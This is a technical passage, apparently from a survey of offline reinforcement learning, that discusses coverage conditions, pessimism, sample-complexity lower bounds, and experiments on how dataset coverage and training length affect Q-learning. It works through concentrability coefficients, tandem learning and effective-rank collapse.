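Only rounds of new targets count towards $k$. Gradient steps within a round affect the bound only through $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$, which they can increase by fitting noise. In the rare-action example, if the rare action's probability under the data distribution is 1/901, then $C$ is 901. After long training, its estimate is wrong by 3, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.1 over the data. Since there is only one step, the discount factor is in effect zero and the bound is 2 × √901 × 0.1,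 or about 6. The return fell from 1 to 0, well within this bound, so the policy can get worse even when $C$ is finite and the guarantee holds.

If some policy can reach a state-action pair that has no probability in the data, $C$ is infinite and the bound rules out neither steady improvement nor collapse. Even a finite upper bound can rule out a decline beyond a certain size but cannot predict one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions. This is true of guarantees that cover every problem of a given kind, but a particular dataset with missing pairs can still produce a good policy, for instance if the value estimates for those pairs happen to start low.

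### From positivity everywhere to one good policy

The strictest assumption is that every state-action pair has at least some fixed positive probability in the data. With 100 states, four actions and a uniform distribution, each pair has probability 1/400, so $C$ is at most 400.

Positivity of the actions alone is a much weaker condition. Chen and Jiang use a tree in which every decision leads to a new branch and only the leaves give rewards, one of them slightly more often than the rest. Suppose there are two actions and the depth is 100, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99. A behaviour policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability fully satisfies positivity, yet it reaches any given leaf with probability $2^{-100}$, so $C$ is about $10^{30}$. They prove that $C$ remains exponential in the depth whatever the data distribution. Coverage therefore depends on the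 environment as well as on the data collection.

A task can have many states without a large $C$. Chen and Jiang also consider tasks in which the learner sees images generated from a small number of underlying situations, such as the cells of a grid. With 100 cells and four actions, some data distribution gives $C = 400$, however many different images there are.

Coverage of all policies is less demanding than a minimum level of coverage for every state-action pair, because it concerns only pairs that some policy can reach. In practice, it may be only slightly easier to achieve. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every pair is reachable by some policy.

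Coverage of one good policy is far easier to obtain. Chen, Chi and colleagues define the single-policy coefficient as

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

where $d^*$ is the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends at a pair and $d^b$ is the pair's probability in the data. If the data come from the optimal policy itself, $C^*$ is 1. In the tree, a dataset in which half the episodes follow the best path has a $C^*$ of at most 2, even if it contains none of the other leaves.

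Chen and colleagues also describe a version of $C^*$ that caps $d^*$ at one over the number of states. Suppose the optimal policy spends half its time at one pair, and the data are uniform over the 400 pairs from before. Then $C^*$ is 200 but the capped coefficient is 4. Many of their results hold with the capped coefficient.

Another coefficient depends on the model. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) takes the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, of the mean squared Bellman error under the target policy to that under the data. This ratio can be finite even when pairs are missing from the data. In the example with values $w$ and $2w$, the Bellman errors are $0.8w$ at the earlier pair and $2w$ at the later one. If the data contain only the earlier pair and the target policy visits both equally often, the ratio is 2.32/0.64, or about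 3.6. But each round of fitting still multiplies $w$ by 1.8, so the iteration diverges. The paper's error bounds don't cover this case because they apply to the limit of fitted Q-iteration, when one exists.

### Why pessimism needs only one good policy

Pessimism subtracts a penalty from each value estimate that depends on how few records support it. In a problem with one state, $A$ actions and reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, Chen and colleagues use the penalty

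$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of records of action $a$ and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The policy then picks the action with the highest penalised average.

The penalty $b_a$ is large enough that, with high probability, every action's true mean lies within $b_a$ of its average. The best action's true mean is then at most its penalised average plus twice its penalty. The chosen action has a penalised average at least as high, and its true mean is no lower than its penalised average. So the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most twice the penalty *of the best action*. This bound doesn't depend on the other actions' penalties, however few records those actions have, so it is enough for the data to cover the best action.

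In the rare-action example, a penalty of $3/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ records lowers the rare action's fully trained estimate from 3 to 3 − 3 = 0 and the common action's from 1 to 1 − 3/30 = 0.9, so the greedy choice is now correct. It is also correct throughout training, because the rare action's penalised estimate rises from −3 towards 0 without passing it, while the common action's rises from −0.1 to almost 0.9 within the first 50 steps.

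The number 3 is close to the 2.96 that the formula gives for two actions and a failure probability of 10%. The formula is for rewards with a standard deviation of 1, but the rare action's rewards have a standard deviation of 3. Tripling the penalty to allow for this gives about −5.9 for the rare action and 0.7 for the common one, so the choice stays the same.

If both estimates start at 5 instead, the common action's penalised estimate soon falls to 0.9, while the rare action's stays at 2 until training samples it. The greedy choice is wrong from about step 13 until the rare action's eighth update, expected near step 7,200, and correct from then on. A run that stops before that update can therefore still end with a bad policy, despite the penalty.

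If the rare action always gives a reward of 3, a pessimistic method won't choose it. Early stopping would probably miss it too, but under pessimism, longer training doesn't help. The guarantee is weak in this case because the best action has only one record, so its penalty is large.

For problems with many steps, Chen and colleagues apply the penalty inside every round of value iteration:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{\,r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - b(s,a),\; 0\Big\}$$

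Here $\hat p$ contains the recorded frequencies of the next states. A pair with no records receives a penalty larger than any possible return, so its estimated value is 0, the lowest possible when rewards cannot be negative. For the other pairs, the penalty shrinks as records accumulate and depends on how much the values of the recorded next states vary. The penalty prevents an overestimate at a missing pair from spreading to the pairs that lead to it. With high probability, the final estimates are no higher than the true values of the learned policy.

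Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final values by $\gamma$, and estimates that start at 0 approach those values from below. After 1,000 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99, the distance is at most 0.004. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that ordinary Q-learning on a table also converges, but to the optimal values for the recorded data. With pessimism, further rounds bring the estimates closer to safe values instead.

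The method requires roughly $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, where $S$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted shortfall itself. For 100 states, a $C^*$ of 2 and a shortfall of 10 out of 100, this is about two million, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. However, the method has to count records, and hardly any state repeats when states are continuous, so algorithms for neural networks, such as conservative Q-learning, need a substitute for the counts.

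Kumar and colleagues analyse a different precaution, which restricts the maximum to policies that take only actions with a behaviour probability above some threshold. As the number of rounds grows, their bound on the error approaches

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of permitted policies, $\bar\delta$ is an average fitting error over the data and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures the loss from excluding the optimal policy. The coefficient $C(\Pi)$ is a weighted average of state coverage over different numbers of steps. A larger set of policies raises $C(\Pi)$ and lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$.

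The restriction makes the coefficient finite, but not necessarily small. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 10%, and data in which the rarest state that the permitted policies reach has a probability of 1%, the upper bound on $C(\Pi)$ is about 8,900 times the behaviour policy's coefficient. The factor in front of the brackets multiplies this by another 9,900.

### An exponential lower bound for linear features

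In ordinary regression, a linear model that can represent the true function needs only data that vary enough in every direction of the feature space. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this is not enough for problems with many steps. With $d$ features and $H$ steps, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, even if the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear and the data cover all directions as evenly as possible.

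The construction has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The first action leads to the special state of the next step, and the second takes an ordinary state to its counterpart at the next step. The data cover only actions taken in ordinary states, so they include transitions into special states but never the reward for acting there. The features make the value of a special state $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state.

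With eight features, this factor is 2, as in the earlier example with $w$ and $2w$. Over ten steps, it compounds to 1,024. In one version of the problem, the final reward from an ordinary state is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the policy's value is 0. In the other version, the average final reward is 1/1,024, and the policy's value is 1. To tell from the available data which version it faces, the learner has to distinguish an average reward of 1/1,024 from 0, which takes on the order of $4^{10}$ records, or about a million. For 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

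One record of an action in the first special state would be enough to tell the two versions apart, because the reward there is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. By the definition of $C$, the data have no coverage of these states, so the result does not contradict the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration. Wang and colleagues show that good coverage of features cannot replace coverage of states unless the model satisfies a condition such as completeness.

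The same difficulty arises in evaluating one fixed policy, which involves no maximum over actions. In their analysis, ordinary least squares is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Large errors can therefore build up over a long horizon even if the policy does not favor overestimated actions. To extend the result to choosing a policy, they add an initial choice between a fixed reward and the hard problem.

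### When full coverage is still not enough

Chen and Jiang suspected in 2019 that finite concentrability and realizability might not be enough without completeness. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that they are not in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In the problems they construct, $C$ is at most 16 and the learner receives two candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, its shortfall can be a constant fraction of the highest possible return.

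The only real decision is at the start. The safe action leads to a state with a known reward of about 3/8 per step. The other action leads at random to one of many intermediate states, and from there to either state X, where the reward is 1 per step forever, or state Y, where it is always 0. The learner has to determine whether the probability of reaching X is 1/4, which makes the safe action better, or 1/2, which makes it worse.

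This would be easy if the records contained only intermediate states that the risky action can reach. But the data also include intermediate states that no policy can reach, and these lead to Y or to a third state, Z. The proportions are as follows:

| | Safe action is better | Risky action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
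| Probability of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall frequency of X, Y and Z in the data | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |

The overall frequencies are identical, so they don't distinguish the cases. A single reward from Z would, but the data contain none, and the definition of coverage doesn't require any because no policy can reach Z. The learner also doesn't know which intermediate states are reachable. Records from the start state reveal some of them, but when there are many such states, hardly any appear again in records of what happens next.

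Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, because leaving out the unreachable states would make the problem easy. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose dataset includes records of it sitting on a shelf that it could never reach by itself.

The result extends to data that real policies could have produced. The number of records must then grow with the number of states (again roughly as a cube root) or exponentially with $C$ or the horizon. The exponential term in $C$ is $2^{C/32}$. This is only 4 when $C$ is 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, so the bound is weak unless $C$ is considerably larger. Both constructions need random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, finite concentrability and realizability are enough.

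Both lower bounds limit what any algorithm can learn from the data, however long it is trained. They don't describe what happens during training.

The table lists these results with others that Che surveys and a more recent one from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026). "Learnable" means that the amount of data needed grows at a moderate rate with the relevant quantities and, except in the first row, does not depend on the number of states.

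| What the model can represent | Coverage | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate value for every pair | One good policy | Yes, with pessimism |
| The ideal target of every function in its class | All policies | Yes |
| Linear Q-functions of all policies | All feature directions | No |
| Q-functions of all policies | All policies | No |
| Linear Q-functions of all policies, with data in complete episodes | All policies | Yes |
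| $Q^*$ and all ideal targets, in a linear class | One good policy | Yes, with linear, deterministic rewards |
| $Q^*$ and all ideal targets, in a general class | One good policy | No |

The last row matters most for deep Q-learning, which approximates $Q^*$ with a general class of functions and usually has data with only partial coverage. Further assumptions, such as a large gap in value between the best action and the others, can make learning possible. But the tabular result for pessimism doesn't automatically apply to a neural network, even one that can represent every target.

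### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of this theory concerns discounted rewards or a fixed number of steps. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies the long-run average reward instead. It proves that covering only the states that a good policy keeps visiting can be insufficient, even with unlimited data. Other states contribute nothing to that average, but a wrong action in a state that the policy should pass through only briefly may prevent it from ever reaching the good part of the environment.

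The guarantee for this remedy requires roughly $T^2$ additional records of the good policy's action in each state, where $T$ is the expected time that policy needs to reach a central state from the worst starting point. If $T$ is 20, that is about 400 records per state, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The number does not grow as the permitted shortfall shrinks.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether an agent should always avoid actions that the data do not cover. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and the other does not appear in the data. An agent that penalizes the unknown action heavily enough always takes the known one. A Bayesian agent averages over the unknown action's plausible success rates, tries it briefly after deployment and keeps whichever action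 works better. If all success rates for the unknown action were equally plausible, an agent that knew from the start which action was better would average 62.5 successes in 100 attempts, compared with 50 for the cautious agent.

Two coverage ratios express the difference. The ratio for the worst plausible environment can grow without limit, while the ratio for the Bayesian average stays bounded. However, the Bayesian agent adapts to what it observes after deployment, which an ordinary greedy policy cannot do. The Bayesian agent also makes mistakes while it adapts, so in the paper's example it does slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unknown action is bad.

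In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) subtract a penalty from the objective for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With this penalty, when the values are stored in a table and the data cover one good policy, the number of records needed for a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the data needed instead of quadrupling it. The shortfall is relative to the best policy under the penalized objective, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

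This faster rate doesn't require pessimism, but without it the bound contains the factor $e^{\eta H(H+1)}$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker pull towards the reference policy. With $\eta = 1$ and $H = 10$ steps, this factor is about $6\times10^{47}$. Adding pessimism removes it and leaves a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of steps. To meet the coverage condition, the dataset has to cover every action that the reference policy allows in the states that the optimal policy visits, because the optimal policy under this objective gives each of those actions some probability. The condition holds automatically if the reference policy is the behaviour policy.

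## Experiments that vary the data

The guarantees above limit how badly a policy can do, but they don't predict how a particular network will behave on a particular dataset. Several groups have tested this by training the same algorithm on different datasets and running the resulting policies in a simulator. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use video games, simulated robots or small grid worlds.

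### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. Their algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. One DDPG agent, the behaviour agent, interacted with the simulator and produced the records. A second DDPG agent learned offline from those records alone. They compared three datasets of a million steps each:

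- Final buffer: everything the behaviour agent did over its whole training, with strong random noise added to its actions so that the data would be diverse.
- Concurrent: both agents trained at the same time from the same growing store of records, with a fifth of the noise setting.
- Expert: records of a fully trained agent.

The offline agent earned much less than the behaviour agent in all three experiments. On the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable even though the data was varied. On the expert data, it soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In the concurrent experiment, it did much worse than the behaviour agent in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the behaviour agent's stayed stable.

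The concurrent result is the most informative because it rules out the easiest explanations for the offline agent's worse performance, which are that expert data may lack examples of mistakes and that a final buffer mixes a beginner's records with later ones. In this experiment, the behaviour agent learned a good policy with the same algorithm, from the same records, at the same time, so the records held enough information and the algorithm could use it. The agents differed only in their random starting weights and in which of them acted. The behaviour agent tried the actions it overrated, so their results entered the data, but it had no particular reason to try actions that only the offline agent overrated. The dataset therefore covered the behaviour agent's errors much better than the offline agent's.

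The standard algorithm, DDPG, also did poorly on 100,000 transitions collected by an expert that took a random action 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. No amount of noise can sample every possible action when actions are continuous and have several dimensions.

### More expert data, and random data

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They repeated the training with different numbers of transitions, but more data did not eliminate the gap between the value estimates and the actual returns. The returns stayed negative, while the estimates became so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms.

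Ordinary overfitting should have faded with more data, as it would in the earlier example with one lucky reward. But an expert acts in much the same way each time, so extra expert data mostly repeats state-action pairs that the dataset already covers well. The experiment therefore raised the sample size but left the coverage roughly unchanged. Because this didn't help, noise in the recorded outcomes is unlikely to be the main cause. More data of a different kind could still help.

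Kumar and colleagues also compared data from a random policy with data from a near-optimal one, using another standard actor-critic method and five runs for each. The method often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. They point out that a random policy gives every action the same probability, so no action is out of distribution in the states it visits. If overfitting were the problem, one would expect the opposite result, because random behaviour leaves fewer records for each state-action pair.

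This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with growing samples. A random policy earns little, so an offline policy can beat its data without being very good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that a random policy covers all the actions only in the states it can reach. Random pushes on the cart-pole have the same problem.

### Two networks, one stream of data

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) turned the concurrent experiment into a method for separating causes, called tandem learning. An active network plays an Atari video game and learns by Double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses one copy of the network to choose the next action and another to estimate that action's value. A passive network with the same architecture but different starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order.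 The passive network also plays the game regularly so that the researchers can measure its return, but neither network trains on those games.

Over 200 million steps, the passive network generally fell far behind. Across 57 games, the two greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of the recorded states on average after 100 million steps. Strong overestimation that grew with training appeared in only about 12 games, so a policy can be poor even when its value estimates don't explode. Suppose both networks correctly value the usual action at 10, but the passive one gives 10.5 to a rarely recorded action that is really worth 2. Its greedy policy will take the worse action, even though no estimate looks absurd.

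To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets, so both networks had the same targets for the same records. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its return improved only a little, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. The targets apply only to the recorded actions, so the two networks could still assign different values to other actions.

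A second design removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one network, then stopped updating it while it continued to generate data. A copy with the same weights continued training on that data. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and that policy generated the data.

They then repeated this test without the maximum in the target. In one version, the copy learned the value of the frozen policy with SARSA, which bootstraps from the action the policy took next. In another, it learned from the recorded returns, without bootstrapping. The error on the recorded data became small, but the policies derived from these values collapsed as badly as before. If the values had been accurate for every action, choosing the highest-valued action in each state could not have produced a policy worse than the frozen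 one. The collapse must therefore have come from wrong values for actions the frozen policy seldom took.

This qualifies the account of Kumar and colleagues, in which errors spread through the targets. Bootstrapping can explain why estimates grow so large, and Ostrovski and colleagues found that it amplifies overestimation. But overrated actions can ruin a policy when it chooses what to do, even if they have never entered a target. The researchers put more weight on the data distribution and on function approximation, meaning the network's way of generalising from recorded pairs to others. Their remaining controls concern these two factors:

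| Change | Result for the passive network |
|---|---|
| The active network takes random actions more often, at rates from 0.1% to 10% | It achieves a larger fraction of the active network's return |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little change |
| The passive network samples from the last 2 or 4 million transitions, not the last million | It falls behind more slowly, but still substantially |
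| A copied network trains on a frozen dataset, not on new data from a frozen policy | It collapses somewhat less rapidly |
| 10% to 20% of each batch comes from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of each batch comes from its own play | The gap disappears |
| Both networks use a different optimiser | Both improve, but the gap remains |
| It learns to copy the active network's outputs | The gap shrinks greatly and closes in some games |
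| Both networks are wider | The gap is smaller on simple control tasks |
| Both networks are deeper | The gap tends to be larger on those tasks |
| It shares all but the last layer with the active network | The gap disappears |

The first two rows both add randomness, but only the first adds records of other actions. In a game with ten actions, a random-action rate of 0.1% produces about 900 non-greedy actions per million steps, and a rate of 10% about 90,000. But random actions also lower the active network's own return, so a higher fraction could partly reflect a lower baseline.

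The last row is the strongest evidence for the role of function approximation. When the passive network could adjust only its final layer, it did as well as the active one on the same data. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that this gave it less freedom to treat different situations as alike. However, the shared layers had also learned as the active network corrected its own mistakes, so the passive network may have benefited from better features as well as from having fewer weights to adjust.

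They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something strongly restrains it. Their experiments support this for Double DQN trained on a few million recent transitions or on data from a single frozen policy. They acknowledge that earlier work obtained strong offline results from a full record of 200 million transitions, and suggest that dataset's size explains the difference.

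### The same pairs with different weights

In tandem learning, some actions are rare and others may be missing. Fu and colleagues ruled out missing actions by calculating the exact target for every state-action pair in eight small tasks and fitting a network to all of them. They varied only each pair's weight in the loss, so any difference in the results came from the weights and not from missing records or noise.

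Three ways of weighting the state-action pairs gave the highest returns for every network size: equal weights, weights that matched the visits of all the policies produced during training, and weights that favoured pairs with large Bellman errors. Weighting pairs by the visits of a single policy gave lower returns, even when that policy was optimal. In general, more even weightings gave higher returns.

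The advantage of equal weights nearly disappeared when the targets came from sampled transitions. For a network with two layers of 64 units, the average return was 0.23 of the optimal policy's without reweighting, 0.25 with equal weights and 0.39 with weights that followed the current policy. Equal weights probably helped so little because they give a lot of influence to pairs with only a few noisy records. These tests collected new data during training, so they are only indirect evidence about a fixed dataset.

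*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) uses a small problem to show how weights alone can reverse a policy. In the first state, action A gives a reward of 100 and has a 1% chance of leading to a second state; otherwise the episode ends. Action B gives a reward of −10 and always leads to the second state. There, A gives −35, B gives 30, and both end the episode. Without discounting, the best policy takes A in the first state and B in the second, for an average return of about 100.

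The model has a separate parameter for B in each state, but it estimates the value of A as $w$ in the first state and $1.25w$ in the second. The true values of A are about 100 and −35, so no $w$ fits both, and the fitted $w$ depends on how often each state-action pair appears in the data.

If the two A pairs are equally common, $w$ settles at about 22.1. The model's estimates are then 22.1 for A and 20 for B in the first state, and 27.6 for A and 30 for B in the second. Both greedy choices are correct, although one estimate is far too low and another far too high.

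Now suppose that 80% of the records of A come from the first state, where it is the right action. This raises $w$ to about 64.6, so the estimated value of A in the second state rises to 80.8, above that of B. Bootstrapping carries the error back to the first state, where B appears to be worth −10 + 80.8 = 70.8, more than A. The greedy policy is wrong in both states and earns −45. More records of the best first action made the policy much worse, even though the dataset contained every state-action pair throughout.

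The policy is fully correct only when between about 48% and 52% of the records of A come from the first state. A larger model could represent all four values exactly, so the proportions would matter less.

### Measuring coverage and quality

To compare many datasets at once, researchers need a number for coverage that they can calculate without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Dataset Characteristics on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two scores, which the enlarged version, *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), defines as follows:

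$$\text{TQ}(D)=\frac{\bar g(D)-\bar g(D_{\min})}{\bar g(D_{\text{expert}})-\bar g(D_{\min})},\qquad \text{SACo}(D)=\frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}$$

Trajectory quality (TQ) measures where the average return of the recorded episodes falls on a scale from 0, for a random policy, to 1, for an expert. If the average return is 20 for the random policy, 200 for the expert and 110 for the recorded episodes, TQ is 0.5. State-action coverage (SACo) is the number of different state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size, which contains everything an online agent did during its training. If the dataset has 30,000 different pairs and the reference dataset has 60,000, SACo is also 0.5.

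The researchers collected data in five ways on six tasks: from a random policy, an expert, a mixture of the two, an expert with 20% random actions, and an agent's whole training run. They repeated this five times, which gave 150 datasets, and trained nine algorithms five times on each, which gave 6,750 policies. DQN and two of its variants needed data with high coverage to find a good policy, while plain imitation needed high-quality data. Methods that keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy did well with high coverage, high quality or moderate amounts of both.

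The coverage score ignores how often each pair occurs, so all the versions of the four-state problem above would receive the same score. Two datasets can also have the same score even if they contain entirely different pairs. When states and actions are continuous, exact repeats are rare, and counting distinct pairs reveals little about how close the data come to the actions a policy will take.

The scoring method is a bigger limitation for studying the effect of longer training. The study ran each policy at regular intervals and kept the best result, so a network that learned a good policy and then lost it would score as well as one that kept it. The results can therefore show which datasets allowed DQN to find a good policy at some point, but not whether the policy later got worse.

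Coverage and quality also tended to move in opposite directions. Expert datasets had the highest quality but low coverage, while random and mixed datasets had low quality but higher coverage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these combinations as typical. Expert data also comes from a narrower behaviour policy, since a deterministic expert takes only one action in each state. When DQN does better on the record of a whole training run than on expert data, the cause could be any of the additional state-action pairs, the variety of policies or the examples of failure.

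### Changing coverage by itself

Santos and colleagues separated coverage from quality more directly. They generated datasets for six small control tasks from policies that ranged from optimal to deliberately bad. They then trained networks on the datasets as collected and on versions with records added so that every state-action pair appeared at least once. The tasks were almost deterministic, so a single record was enough to show what an action did.

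Offline DQN struggled to reach the best returns when trained on near-optimal data as collected. Adding the extra records substantially improved its performance in all six tasks, but made little difference to conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates of actions that are rare in the data. Both versions of the dataset contained the same good episodes, so the missing state-action pairs must account for much of DQN's trouble. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between random and expert datasets, which differ in many other ways.

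Returns fell when the data distribution was far from that of any optimal policy, even though the data included every state-action pair. Santos and colleagues suggest that such data hinder the spread of correct values from one state to another. The concentrability coefficient is finite once every pair appears, but it may still be very large.

Complete coverage wasn't necessary either. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, DQN achieved 97% of the best return when trained on data that covered 68% of the state-action pairs, compared with 94% when trained on uniform data that covered all of them.

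Later studies extend the comparison to other problems. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents, finds that performance correlates strongly with coverage and less strongly with trajectory quality, except with expert or fully random data. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) varies the number of training tasks and the number of recorded learning histories for each. All the methods improved as either number grew, but more histories usually mean more records, so this doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

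van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, come closer to separating coverage from quality in factory scheduling, where a policy assigns operations to machines. They trained an actor-critic method with a conservative penalty on schedules from simple priority rules, from a genetic algorithm (which improves schedules by repeated variation and selection), from both, and from random choices. The gap in the table is the percentage by which the learned policy's schedules took longer than reference solutions, so lower is better.

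| Source of the data | Coverage relative to priority rules | Trajectory quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | 1.0 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both | 4.0 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

The data from priority rules and from random choices have the same average quality, but the random data contain almost eight times as many different pairs and led to better schedules. The genetic algorithm's data have the highest quality and gave the worst result. Across these datasets and four others, coverage had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the gap, while quality had no significant correlation with it. But the differences in the gap are modest, and the results on priority rules varied by 1.7 percentage points between runs.

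van Remmerden and colleagues also trained implicit Q-learning, which never uses the value of an unrecorded action in its targets. It did worst on the random data. This fits the idea that coverage matters most to methods that do use such values. On the random data, the main method hardly needed its conservative penalty. Removing it raised the gap by less than 5% of its original size, perhaps because few actions were unfamiliar.

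The four additional datasets test whether the method simply suits random data. In all four, the scheduler mostly followed priority rules and chose at random 10% or 20% of the time. Two of them also included the genetic algorithm's schedules. The best results came from the dataset with the widest coverage, although it kept all the genetic algorithm's schedules. But it also contained more schedules than the random dataset, and the researchers don't claim that coverage was the only cause.

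Scheduling has two features that favour random data. The reward for each decision directly measures how much that decision lengthens the schedule, and every complete schedule has the same number of decisions, however bad those decisions are. To test the second feature, the researchers gave each episode a 10% chance of ending at every step, which made later states scarce. On small problems, the gap rose from 11.6% to 39.1% after training on random data, and from 11.9% to 27.4% after training on data from priority rules. Random data went from the best of the four sources to the worst.

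## Experiments that vary the amount of training

Comparing datasets shows what an algorithm can learn from them, but not when its policy starts to get worse. To study that, researchers vary the number of updates and keep the algorithm and data source fixed. In DQN, more training means more gradient steps and more rounds of new targets. Several groups have also measured what happens inside the network during long runs.

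### More gradient steps per sample

Fu and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps per sample in their eight small tasks. In each iteration, the algorithm added 32 new samples to a store and fitted the network to targets computed from stored transitions. Intermediate numbers of steps gave the best returns. With too few steps the network learned slowly, while with too many it could improve quickly at first but ended up worse.

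New transitions kept arriving in this experiment, so the policy could still try an action it overrated and correct the estimate. The harm therefore more likely came from noise in the samples than from missing state-action pairs. To measure overfitting separately, the researchers saved the sequence of Q-functions from one training run, then repeated each fit with different amounts of data. The true Bellman error was lower with more samples, which is consistent with overfitting. Larger networks still earned higher returns than small ones, because the small networks' inability to represent the values did more harm.

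They then tested how much perfect early stopping could help. In each round they trained the network until it had fully fitted its targets, then kept the intermediate version with either the lowest true Bellman error or the highest true return. Both rules use information that an offline learner doesn't have, and both gave only a modest improvement. However, both rules set the stopping point within each round, not the number of rounds. The version with the highest return can also have poor value estimates, which are then used to compute the next round's targets. The result therefore doesn't show how much it would help to stop a whole offline run at its highest return.

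Moving targets did little harm by themselves. With exact targets for every state-action pair, the researchers slowed the targets down by mixing them with the network's previous values:

$$\text{target} = \alpha\,\mathcal{T}Q + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

Each round then multiplies the largest error by $1-\alpha+\alpha\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is 0.999, so learning takes about ten times as many rounds. In most cases, the ordinary targets ($\alpha = 1$) gave the fastest learning and the best final returns. Slower targets helped only with the two smallest networks, and only slightly.

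### How repeated bootstrapping lowers the effective rank

A Q-network's last layer computes each value as a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is the output of the layer before it. If two pairs have the same features, they must have the same value. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent features a network really uses. They put the features of a batch of pairs into a matrix $\Phi$ and calculated its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which show how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up 99% of the total:

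$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\Big\}$$

If four features have singular values of 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two values make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

The main Atari experiments trained DQN on 2.5 million transitions, a random 5% of those recorded during an online agent's training. The standard offline run had 500 iterations of 62,500 gradient steps each, with 32 transitions per step. That is about 31 million gradient steps, so each transition was used 400 times on average. After an initial learning period, the effective rank dropped steeply, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. The drop generally began around when the return peaked, and the two then fell together.

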